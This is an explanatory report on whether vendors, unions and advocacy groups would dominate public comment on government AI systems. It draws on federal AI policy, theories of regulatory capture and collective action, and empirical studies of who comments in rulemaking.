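# Would Organized Interests Capture Open Public Review of Government AI?

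## What public review of government AI is, and what would count as capture

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to judge benefit claims, direct police patrols, screen travelers and answer questions from the public. *Government AI* means any AI or automated decision system that a public body uses or buys to do its own work. A *public review channel* is a formal way for people outside government to examine and comment on such a system. Civil-liberties groups and many legal scholars want more of these channels. The worry is that ordinary residents won't take part and that *organized interests* will dominate, meaning firms, trade associations, unions, advocacy groups and other bodies with staff or money to press their case.

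Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to search unemployment claims for signs of fraud. *Creating Transparency and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems for Administrative Agencies* (Wei, 2020) reports that about 70% of the software's fraud findings were wrong and that the state mistakenly fined 44,000 people as a result.

Residents could have had a say at several points. While the state was choosing the software, they could have asked whether the state needed automated fraud findings at all. Before the launch, legal-aid lawyers could have asked which patterns the software treated as fraud, and whether a person would check each finding before a fine went out. The vendor knew the most at the start, but after the launch the accused claimants had the best evidence of the software's errors, because they knew they had not cheated.

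Public review is hard to time. In her policy brief *Democratizing AI*, Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that the public should participate at every stage, especially early, because officials who have settled on a plan seldom give it up. But early on, laypeople have little to react to, and the people with the most to say are those who sell or study such systems for a living. Residents also can't take part unless they know the system exists. New Orleans police hired the data company Palantir to build a predictive policing system in 2012, and members of the city council learned of it only from a press report in 2018.

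### Three forms of channel

Reformers propose open written comment more often than any other form of public review. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, included it in the "algorithmic impact assessment" that it proposed in 2018 and summarized in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Algorithms Are Making Government Decisions. The Public Needs to Have a Say*. Before buying a system, an agency would disclose the system's purpose, reach and possible effects on legally protected groups. The agency would then explain how the system works and what biases it may have, and give outside researchers real access to it. The public could comment before, during and after the assessment, and could in some cases challenge the decision to adopt the system. AI Now wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy over whatever reviewers need, but it left open who would pay the outside researchers.

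Wei's version is narrower. He asked the White House to require agencies to seek public comment on automated systems that play a large part in running benefit programs. An agency would take comment on an in-house system after developing it but before using it, and on a purchased system after picking a vendor but before signing the contract. It would publish a cost-benefit analysis, error rates broken down by race, gender and class, a description of the training data, and how people harmed by the system could seek redress. Selected academics, think tanks or advocacy organizations could run their own tests. Both proposals reserve a special role for expert outsiders, many of whom would be organized interests.

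With a standing commission, a city appoints a small group of residents who meet regularly, read the agency's paperwork on each new tool and advise elected officials on whether to approve it. The best-known example is the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, which reviews the city's surveillance technology. Members can build up knowledge that one-time commenters lack. But because the group is small, whoever influences the appointments or attends every meeting may have a large effect on its advice.

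In a *lay panel*, residents chosen by lottery to match the population hear evidence and then advise. In 2018, the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, proposed using citizens' juries of this kind for automated decision systems. A lobby group cannot volunteer its own people for a lottery, but it can try to shape the panel's question, briefing papers or list of expert witnesses.

### What governments now have to do

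US federal policy requires something weaker than any of these. The current instruction to agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are managed. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, safety, access to services and similar matters. OMB presumes that this category includes software that decides eligibility for federal benefits or detects fraud against government services. A federal system like Michigan's would therefore probably qualify, but the memorandum does not cover state systems.

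For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and offer appeals when appropriate. They must also give end users and the public an option to submit feedback "where appropriate", and must use that feedback in their decisions. OMB suggests watching people use the system, requesting comments in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), surveying customers, holding public hearings, or providing a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. An agency could plausibly meet this requirement with the sheet alone. It need not publish a proposal first or reply to anyone, and OMB notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

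*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the consultation duty, including the words "where appropriate", to the memorandum that OMB issued under President Biden in 2024. The larger loss came in 2025, when OMB dropped the requirements that agencies notify people harmed by an AI-aided decision and keep a way to opt out. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) adds that a specific duty to give the public plain-language notice of AI systems also disappeared. Notice matters a good deal to who dominates review, because a claimant may not know that a system is in use, while its vendor always does.

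It is hard to tell how much consultation happens. Agencies list their AI systems in a yearly inventory, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has them state what steps they took to consult "end users of this AI use case and the public". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the answers, lists 445 high-impact systems, of which 47 had consultation in place, 81 had it in progress, and 317 had no answer. The last figure overstates how often agencies failed to answer, since OMB put the question only to fully deployed systems. A positive answer may also mean only that the agency asked its staff, since the end users of its AI are often its own doctors or caseworkers.

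Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) avoids the first problem by looking only at deployed systems. It found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Agencies may since have supplied some of what was missing. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which lists more such systems than any other agency, filled in the missing fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems around the April 2026 compliance deadline.

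An agency can also end the feedback duty for a system by taking it out of the high-impact category. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems this way by April 2026, FedScoop reported, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. The government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. OMB's own list, however, presumes that pre-employment screening falls inside it. Limited pilots are also exempt from the feedback duty. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would raise risks overall or seriously impede critical operations.

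OMB tells agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, which gives outsiders something to examine. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in that policy, including its bans on certain uses. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the policy provides for neither public notice nor an expiry date. The department does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's publication rule should still apply, but it is unclear whether it will in practice.

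Under the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department must complete a scored questionnaire before it puts an automated decision system into production, and must publish the result. The score assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as expert peer review and a final decision by a human. The questionnaire asks about consultation with people inside and outside government, but the department does not have to open a comment period. Canadians can therefore read the result without being guaranteed a chance to respond, while in the United States agencies decide whether to offer that chance. For deployed high-impact systems, the US federal inventory also asks agencies whether they completed an impact assessment and what impacts they foresee, but it does not ask for the assessment itself.

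### Notice and comment, step by step

Most proposals for open comment borrow from *notice and comment*, the procedure federal agencies follow when they write regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, with its legal authority for acting.
2. It opens a *docket*, the public file that holds the proposal and the comments on it, and takes written comments from anyone, typically for 30 to 60 days.
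3. Staff read and sort the comments. The agency must consider the relevant material in them, and a federal appeals court has warned that relying on badly skewed staff summaries may breach that duty.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it raises a point that, were it correct, would call for a change in the rule.
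5. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary" and "capricious" if the agency ignored an important problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence.

The enforceable part of public review is the agency's duty to answer comments. As Ascher and Lewis explain in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, agencies have broad discretion in how they consider comments but must address the significant ones. They don't have to side with the majority. Ten thousand identical letters against a rule require only one answer, while a single engineer who shows that the agency misread its data can force it to reconsider or defend itself in court. A comment counts if it is *substantive*, meaning that it gives a reason, fact or specific change the agency could act on. This standard keeps mass mailings from deciding the outcome by numbers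 alone, but it also favors people who can read a technical file and write in the form that lawyers expect.

The 2024 memorandum on government AI went through a similar process. OMB published a draft in November 2023 with eight questions and received 208 submissions in about five weeks. It issued its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), on March 28, 2024, the same day as the final text. The public could therefore comment on the policy that governs federal AI, as it later could on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. But Wei pointed out in 2020 that agencies generally developed and used individual automated decision systems without notice and comment, and OMB's 2025 memorandum lets each agency decide whether to take public comment on a system.

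### What would count as capture

Capture means that an organized interest has caused a lasting shift in public decisions toward itself and away from the public interest. This adapts the definition that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss gave in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. It is stricter and more useful than the common use of "capture" for any outcome that pleases a lobby. Carpenter and Moss had regulated industries in mind, but with government AI the interested party may instead be a vendor, a police union or an advocacy group. There is no good reason to exempt a group because its cause is attractive.

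Carpenter warned in the same book against the common shortcut of inferring capture from a rule that matches what an industry wanted. The officials may have favored the policy before anyone lobbied them, the industry may have had the better argument, or a group may have asked for what it expected to get anyway. Under Carpenter's test, anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about.

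Suppose Michigan had opened a docket on its fraud software, the vendor had argued that publishing the source code would help cheats, and the state had then kept the code secret. That decision alone would not show capture, because even Wei, who wants far more disclosure than Michigan ever gave, would have agencies generally withhold source code and training data to protect privacy and the integrity of the system. To call the result capture, one would need evidence that the state had planned to publish the code, that the vendor's comment changed that plan, and that secrecy left claimants worse off.

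A docket with no trace of industry influence does not show that industry had none. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal systems whose origins agencies disclosed. A vendor talks to the agency throughout the sale, so it may not need to file a comment. The fair comparison for public review is the private conversation that would otherwise settle the matter, and even a review that vendors dominate could be better than a purchase that no outsider saw.

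Three questions follow from the definition, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

Researchers can compare the people who comment in a docket or attend a hearing with the people the decision affects. The gap between the two groups is *participation bias*. Gilman notes that the people who come to public hearings tend to have more money and education, while others are working or looking after children. A mismatch is only a warning sign, because one legal-aid office may accurately represent thousands of claimants who never take part.

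The usual way to find out whose input changes the decision is to compare the draft with the final version and look for changes that particular commenters requested. Carpenter's warning applies most strongly here, because two parties may have asked for the same change, or the agency may have planned it already.

To judge whether a change harms the public interest, someone has to state the standard in advance. For a fraud detector, it might combine the share of false accusations, the money recovered and the time it takes a wrongly accused person to clear their name. People will disagree over the weights, and a change that speeds up payments may also let more fraud through. Capture requires the same interest to keep winning across many decisions at the public's expense, so one change is not enough to show it, even if the change is clearly harmful.

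## Why theory predicts that organized groups will dominate

Participation bias can arise without any misconduct. When a decision matters a little to each of many people, none of them has much reason to comment on it, even if their combined stake is larger than that of everyone who does. If a group wins, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each does best by leaving the work to the others. Mancur Olson made this argument in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* and restated it in *Collective Action* (2008), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*.

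Written as a rule, a party takes part when

*p* × *S* > *C*

Here *S* is what the party would gain from the outcome it wants, *p* is how much taking part raises the chance of that outcome, and *C* is the money, time and effort that taking part requires, including finding out about the review and reading the file.

Suppose a state invites comments before it signs a contract for software that looks for benefit fraud. (All the numbers here are invented.) The vendor would make $5 million. The software would falsely accuse 1% of the state's 100,000 claimants and cost each of those people $20,000. Claimants would lose $20 million in total, four times what the vendor would make, but only $200 each on average. An effective comment takes a lawyer and an engineer, costs $40,000, and changes the chance that the state signs by 5 percentage points. A claimant could instead write a short letter, which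 takes $25 worth of time and barely changes that chance.

| | Vendor, detailed comment | One claimant, detailed comment | One claimant, short letter | All claimants together, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake (*S*) | $5,000,000 | $200 | $200 | $20,000,000 |
| Change in the odds (*p*) | 5 points | 5 points | 0.01 points | 5 points |
| Expected gain (*p* × *S*) | $250,000 | $10 | $0.02 | $1,000,000 |
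| Cost (*C*) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $25 | $40,000 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they could organize |

The vendor would submit a comment even if it changed the odds by only 1 percentage point. The claimants could fund an equally good comment with 40 cents each, but a claimant who doesn't pay gets the same benefit as one who does, and collecting the money would probably cost more than 40 cents per person. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce 2015) gives a similar example of an air-quality rule that is worth $10 to each of 300 million people and costs ten firms $100 million each. The public would gain three times what the firms would lose, but no member of the public would sensibly spend more than $10 learning about the rule.

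The claimants' chances improve after the launch. By then the 1,000 people the state has falsely accused know they were affected, and if a review could reopen their cases, each would have $20,000 at stake. A detailed comment would be worth $1,000 to each of them, so it would make sense for 50 of them to share its cost. They would still have to find each other, though, and only the agency has a list of their names.

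Legal scholars report the pattern that this sum predicts. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, call it "well established" that regulated parties often dominate the part of rulemaking that deals with a proposal's substance. But large groups don't always lose. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modeled groups that lobby against each other. If the burden on each person rises steeply enough with effort, the larger group does better because it can spread the work across more people. If the burden rises more slowly, the larger group can still do better when enough of the prize is public, meaning that one member's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

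Accurate fraud software would be such a prize for claimants. But the model seems to fit a docket less well than a contest that a group can win by turning out more people, such as filling a council chamber, because a hundred thousand five-minute letters cannot replace an engineer's analysis.

### Who is already organized

Olson thought a group could act together if it was small or could offer its members something that outsiders don't get. Unions often make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer referrals and insurance. The unemployed have no job to tie membership to and no workplace where they would meet.

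Vendors of government AI are few and have large contracts at stake. Olson also noticed that the group member with the most to gain often does the work for everyone, so one comment from the largest vendor may serve the whole industry. But a vendor has little reason to comment if its contract is safe, because *p* is then close to zero.

Police departments and police unions already have lawyers and staff when a review opens, and officers pay union dues mainly for reasons other than influencing reviews. A police union might support a tool that predicts burglaries and oppose one that scores officers. Caseworkers' unions may object to software that takes over their members' work. Their objections will sometimes help claimants, but a union can also defend slow manual processing that claimants dislike.

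Civil-liberties and legal-aid groups are harder for Olson's theory to explain, since people can benefit from their work without contributing. Yet *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) recounts that the political scientists Burdett Loomis and Allan Cigler saw a "participation revolution" of citizen groups by the early 1980s. But these groups depend on donors, and it is easier to raise money over face-recognition cameras than over a threshold in benefits software. They may also want a ban where benefits claimants would settle for faster payments.

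The agency that runs the system is also an organized interest. In an ordinary rulemaking, an agency usually decides how other people must behave. When it reviews its own AI, it describes the system, picks the questions and the deadline, reads the comments and makes the decision, and it has a budget and a reputation to protect. It may side with the vendor without any lobbying, which would not count as capture under Carpenter's test.

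### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and their benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. A Stanford course handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), lists river and harbor projects as a case where a few gain and everyone pays, and closing tax loopholes as a case where a few pay and everyone gains. Government AI has cases of all four types.

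| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example in government AI | Who has most reason to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | Buying software to detect benefit fraud | The vendor |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Making vendors publish error rates | Vendors, and an advocacy group if one takes up the cause |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Buying software that takes over caseworkers' tasks | The vendor and the caseworkers' union |
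| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A chatbot for routine tax questions | Hardly anyone |

These placements are rough. Fraud software may save money for many taxpayers. Its category also depends on the proposal under review, since buying the software is client politics and requiring its vendor to publish error rates is entrepreneurial politics. Predictive policing is the hardest case to place. Its costs may fall heavily on a few neighborhoods, which by Wilson's logic should produce a fight between two motivated sides, but the residents may have no organization to represent them.

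According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson himself thought the theory that industries generally capture their regulators was misguided, and he sent students into agencies in the late 1970s partly to test it. He expected activists to sometimes act as a "vicarious representative" of the public, and he observed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry.

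William Gormley, another political scientist, was less hopeful about issues that are highly complex and of little interest to the public. He expected "board room politics" on those issues, in which one set of interests works out the policy with the agency, largely out of sight. Most government AI probably belongs in that group, and few people could name one of the 445 high-impact systems in the federal inventory.

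### Information capture

Olson treats the burden of taking part as a given. The law professor Wendy Wagner pointed out that participants can increase it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how some participants gain control over a rule by supplying more technical material than others can follow or answer.

Courts limit the length of briefs, but commenters can file as much as they like in a docket and leave others to read it. Since the agency has to answer every significant comment, a firm's lawyers have good reason to raise every objection they can think of. Small groups must then read all of it or drop out. If they drop out, the agency receives many arguments from one side, which can also sue, and nobody outside government checks which arguments are wrong or trivial.

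To continue the invented example, suppose a legal-aid office can spare 100 hours for the fraud software, and the vendor files 3,000 pages of test reports. At 20 pages an hour, the office would use all its time reading the first 2,000 pages and have none left to write anything.

Wagner thinks that information capture can happen even if the vendor filed those pages in good faith and the officials are trying hard to resist its influence. Older accounts of capture depended on bribes or promises of jobs. Some firms do act deliberately. A 1978 book by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, which Wagner and colleagues quote, advised firms that could not legally withhold a damaging document to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material".

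Participants also drop out as a rulemaking moves from one stage to the next. When EPA wrote a rule on wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups commented, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund won points during the comment period but undercut those gains by staying out of the lawsuit.

The argument carries over to government AI only in part. Commenters often have no right to sue over an AI system, so a vendor has less reason to file large numbers of objections, and the agency has less reason to read them. The agency's own paperwork may be the greater burden. Wagner argues that agencies can practice information capture too, and cites a 1997 federal review which found that agencies generally wrote environmental impact statements to be "litigation-proof" rather than candid. Algorithmic impact assessments could go the same way. Scholars also disagree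 about how common information capture is. The law professor Steven Croley, writing in 2008, found little or no support for it, because groups that disagree with biased information have the chance to rebut it.

### How biased commenters can still inform an official

Croley's objection has a formal counterpart in economics. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that an official can sometimes learn the truth from people who all have a stake in the decision.

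Suppose everyone knows the fraud software's false-accusation rate is between 0 and 10%, with every value equally likely. Only the vendor knows the actual figure, but the official can check any figure the vendor gives. If every vendor stayed silent, the official would assume 5%, so a vendor with a rate of 3% would rather disclose it. Once all vendors below 5% do so, the official would assume about 7.5% for a silent vendor, and a vendor with 6% would want to disclose too. This continues until only a vendor with the worst possible rate has nothing to gain by disclosing it. The official learns the rate without hearing from any opponent, by assuming that a silent vendor has a bad one.

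For this to work, the official must know that the figure exists and what the vendor wants, and must be able to check the answer. If the official lacks that knowledge or skepticism, competition between commenters generally can't make up for it, though it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

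A vendor wants the public to know if its system's error rate is low, while a legal-aid office wants the public to know if it is high. One well-informed opponent could therefore be enough to bring out the evidence on error rates, however many comments the vendor's allies file. But the legal-aid office can't reveal a test result that the vendor keeps secret, and some facts have no one to raise them, such as errors that affect speakers of a rare language who have no group representing them.

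One remedy is to pay for an advocate for the unorganized side. The Center for Progressive Reform describes a proposal from the War on Poverty era for a "People's Counsel" who would represent the poor in all federal rulemaking that substantially affected them.

Opposing commenters help less when they can misreport the facts. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari ran a laboratory experiment in which equally informed people with opposing interests advised a decision-maker and could misreport the facts at a cost. Hearing from two of them led to no better decisions than hearing from one. A laboratory game is very different from a public docket, but the result suggests that independent testing of the software may matter more than a second opinion about it.

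The theory also assumes that the official wants the right answer, but an agency that has already defended the software before the legislature may not. A subtler problem is that officials may come to think as the industry does, which Engstrom (2013) describes as "cognitive" or "cultural" capture. They would then not notice the industry's bias, so they would not discount it.

### What firms can do without an open channel

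Open comment therefore looks like a poor way to hear from claimants, but closing it would not stop the vendor from influencing officials. Firms can also reach them through advisory committees, personal meetings and social gatherings (Tai 2019). These contacts often matter more than comments. Agencies make many of their most important decisions on a rule well before they publish a proposal, and Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski add in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies are generally most open to alternatives then. According to Pierce, regulated firms dominate the private meetings held in this early period. Courts encourage early decisions because they may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the published proposal. A signed contract probably also discourages later changes to a government AI system, because those changes cost money.

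Wagner and Komesar use the term "comparative institutional analysis" for weighing one way of making decisions against another, and here the comparison favors an open channel. The vendor is already in touch with the agency and can make another argument by phone, while a legal-aid office may have no such contact. If the state closes the docket, taking part becomes hardly more difficult for the vendor but much more difficult for its most likely opponent.

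An open docket could still do harm. If the agency and the vendor have already settled the matter, the comment period gives them a record of consultation to show critics and gives the vendor another chance to press its case. Whether the docket does more harm than good would depend largely on timing and disclosure. If the state publishes the vendor's claims about accuracy and savings before it signs the contract, a legal-aid lawyer can challenge them while the state can still easily refuse. If the docket opens after the signing, the lawyer has to persuade the state to break the contract.

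## Counts of who takes part in open comment processes

Agencies rarely take comment on individual AI systems, so the best test of these predictions comes from ordinary federal rulemaking. Most agencies post their proposed rules and the comments they receive on Regulations.gov. Researchers have used those files and the agencies' own dockets to count who comments.

### How many comments a docket draws

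Most proposed rules receive few or no comments. In *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord examined more than 25,000 proposed rules that agencies opened for comment online between 2005 and 2020. Over a third received no comments, and about another third received ten or fewer. His *Supplementary Figures* show that most rules drew fewer than ten comments in each of those years. FiscalNote, a company that sells policy-tracking software, found a median of three comments per docket under both Obama and Trump in *How Regulatory Comments Have Changed From Obama to Trump*. The averages were much higher, at 253 and 2,605 respectively, because a few dockets received an enormous number of comments.

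Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found a similarly lopsided distribution in 62,432 rulemaking dockets with 19.77 million published comments. The mean is about 317 comments per docket, but hardly any docket received close to that number. Yearly volume rose from about 279,000 comments in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The growth came from a small but growing number of dockets with very large organized responses, not from agencies opening more dockets.

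The comment totals that reporters quote can be badly wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had also written of 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants that had drawn about 164,000. The Government Accountability Office had earlier found that some of the site's totals did not match what agencies received. Marcum and Paine avoid the problem by counting only comments that agencies published.

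A notice about one agency's fraud detector or chatbot would probably draw very few comments. If it drew three, one letter from the vendor would make up a third of them.

### Technical rules and the industries they regulate

*Rulemaking in the Shade*, the article by Wagner, Barnes and Peters that supplied the wood-preserving example, has the most detailed count of participation in obscure technical rules. It covers 90 rules on toxic air pollution that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009, each limiting emissions from one kind of plant, such as boat factories or coke ovens. Law students used EPA's index of each docket to record the letters, calls and meetings, with the date and the side each came from. The researchers also used other public records to trace lawsuits before and after each rule.

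| Stage of a rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suing EPA to issue the rule on time | No suits identified | Probably all the suits, which led to 66 of the 90 rules |
| Before the proposal | About 170 contacts per rule | 0.7 contacts per rule |
| Comment period | 81% of comments, and a part in every rule | 4% of comments, and a part in 48% of rules |
| Petitions and lawsuits after the final rule | 9 rules, plus 7 jointly | 4 rules, plus 7 jointly |

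The gap was widest before EPA published anything. About half of industry's early contacts were answers to EPA's requests for information, and the rest, about 84 per rule, were informal. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. The law does not require EPA to log these early contacts, so the real number is probably higher. Former EPA employees told the researchers that staff who kept logs did so regardless of who was calling.

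EPA staff had good reasons to make those calls. One official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whom Wagner and colleagues quote, that without industry's help the agency would write rules that were "ridiculous because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official told him about spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation full of technical data and giving it to the agency before the agency had properly started its own work. An agency that buys AI depends on its vendor in much the same way.

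Public interest groups focused on getting EPA to issue the rules faster. EPA kept missing the deadlines Congress had set, and groups that sued over a missed deadline needed little evidence and almost always won. But Wagner and colleagues suspect that these victories may have made EPA rely even more on industry for facts, because the agency was in a hurry and no environmental group was checking the details. They assumed, without checking each case, that environmental groups had filed the suits.

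Industry and state governments commented more on rules that would cost over $100 million a year. Public interest groups did not, but they commented more on rules that major newspapers covered. The newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules in 19 years, and public interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments on those 12 and 1.4 on the others. About 60% of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups may have attracted the reporters rather than responded to the coverage.

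The imbalance between business and public interest groups in the air-toxics rules is near the extreme. In an earlier study of 40 rules from four agencies, which Wagner and colleagues use as a comparison, business wrote 57% of the comments and public interest groups wrote 6%. Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96% of 25 significant EPA rules from 1989 to 1991, and national environmental groups in 44%. The difference is probably because each air-toxics rule concerned a single industry, as a software contract concerns a single vendor.

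### Money within each group

"Business" is a crude category, because a small bank and a very large one may want different rules. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) compared organizations of the same type. Judge-Lord and the Daniel Carpenter who set the test for capture are both co-authors. The researchers collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings by seven agencies under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. They matched commenters' names to databases of nearly 500,000 banks, credit unions, listed companies and nonprofits, which gave the wealth of both those that commented and those that did not.

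Richer organizations commented more in every category. Nonprofits that commented had about $98 million in assets on average, compared with about $9 million for those that did not. For credit unions, the figures were $675 million and $183 million. Banks that commented had over three times the assets of banks that did not.

For-profit organizations were more likely to comment, as were wealthier ones. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 3% of savings associations, 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other nonprofits. In the researchers' model, a commercial bank with around $1 billion in assets has a 29% chance of commenting, compared with 12% for a nonprofit savings association with the same assets. One would expect both results from Olson's theory.

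The matching covers 52,672 comments from 5,869 organizations. It excludes comments from individuals by design, and it misses neighborhood groups that appear in none of the databases. Still, if the finding about nonprofits holds for a review of government AI, the civil-society comments would come mainly from a few well-funded national organizations, and a local tenants' union or legal-aid office would usually be missing.

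Private meetings were at least as lopsided as comments. When the Federal Reserve was working on limits to debit-card fees, its officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and some larger regional banks, but not with any small bank, although small banks also expected the limits to hurt them. In a 2013 study, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec counted meetings about the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Financial firms, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the meetings that agencies held before proposing the rule. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Krawiec also found that comments from financial firms were longer and more detailed than those from other firms.

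### Mass comment campaigns

Different groups dominate the processes that draw the most comments. In a *mass comment campaign*, an organization prompts many real people to submit identical or similar comments. Judge-Lord found these campaigns by searching for shared ten-word phrases, much as plagiarism software does. He and his assistants then read at least one comment from every cluster of 100 or more and traced it to the organization behind it.

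Between 2005 and 2020, agencies invited comments on 42,426 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov. Campaigns targeted 816 of them, or about 2%. Those 816 dockets received 99% of the comments, some 58 million, and nearly all of these were form letters. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, a climate rule for power plants, received the most, about 4.4 million.

That 58 million is about three times what Marcum and Paine counted over a longer period. Much of the difference probably comes from form letters, since some agencies publish one sample letter and record only how many copies arrived.

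Ten organizations mobilized 44% of the comments. Nine of them are environmental groups, led by the Natural Resources Defense Council with 5.9 million comments and the Sierra Club with 5.1 million. The tenth, CREDO, is a general progressive group. The top 100 organizations mobilized about three quarters of all comments.

Business groups with far more money seldom ran comment campaigns. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied on 399 rules and ran campaigns on three of them in its own name, though it also paid for some through front groups. Judge-Lord explains this with an idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: a group that is winning without public attention has no reason to attract it, while the losing side gains by drawing more people in. Companies therefore campaign mostly in reply to someone else's campaign. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limits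 on payday loans in 2016, the lender Axcess Financial had its shop staff collect comments from customers, many of whom wrote some version of "Do not close this store".

Whether comments support or oppose a draft rule depends on the politics of the groups that run the campaigns. Most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. Comment totals are therefore a poor measure of public opinion, because they mainly reflect which organizations have the largest mailing lists.

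Judge-Lord classified coalitions as serving public or private interests, and some of those decisions were close. He classified a labor union as private if it lobbied alongside businesses and as public if it lobbied with health or safety groups. A different rule would reclassify some comments but would not change the list of organizations at the top.

That list is a reason to doubt that campaigns would draw the public into most AI reviews, because none of the 100 organizations works mainly on technology or digital rights. The data leave out the Federal Communications Commission, which has its own comment system. Its proposals on net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers may favor some traffic, drew over 20 million comments, many of them from fake identities. So a technology issue can draw a large number of comments, but that dispute was about everyone's internet service.

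### What one comment stands for

A form letter and a 100-page brief each count as one comment, so who dominates a docket depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose an environmental group sends 9,000 copies of a one-page letter, a trade association files a 100-page brief, and nine of its member companies send two pages each. The environmental side then has 99.9% of the comments, one of the eleven different texts, and one of the two coalitions.

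The number of participants a study finds also depends on what it counts. Earlier researchers reported 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules, almost 50 per rule. Judge-Lord argues that these were mostly local chapters and allies of the same few coalitions, and that an EPA rule seldom has more than two or three coalitions running campaigns. A single comment can also represent several organizations. The law firm White & Case wrote one on a whistleblower rule for the US Chamber of Commerce, Verizon and three others. Signature lists can overlap too. Two groups funded by the American Petroleum Institute each submitted signatures on an offshore drilling plan, and most of the people on the two lists were the same.

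The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* describes a "two-tiered regulatory system" within comment dockets. Its researchers read all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules from the Biden years. Comments from individuals were mostly anonymous, and the vast majority were identical campaign copies with little new information. The upper tier consisted of "repeat players", which the center says overburden agencies by "packing the record". The center campaigns for wider participation, and climate rules attract more form letters than most. Holm and Goodwin (2025), who also studied five energy and environmental proposals, count both national public interest organizations and business lobbies as repeat players. Both are professional participants, unlike a resident with a complaint about a benefits system.

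Neither a campaign's size nor a company's share of the comments measures influence, since a rule may change because of one comment or none.

### Specialists and individuals

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, sorts comments by content as well as counting them. It contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, including 30.6 million from the Federal Communications Commission. The researchers grouped near-identical comments so that a campaign would not swamp the rest. They then used a language model to label each commenter as a specialist or generalist and as an individual, company, law firm, union, advocacy group, expert body or government. In a sample of labels from across the project, human checkers agreed with the model about 95% of the time.

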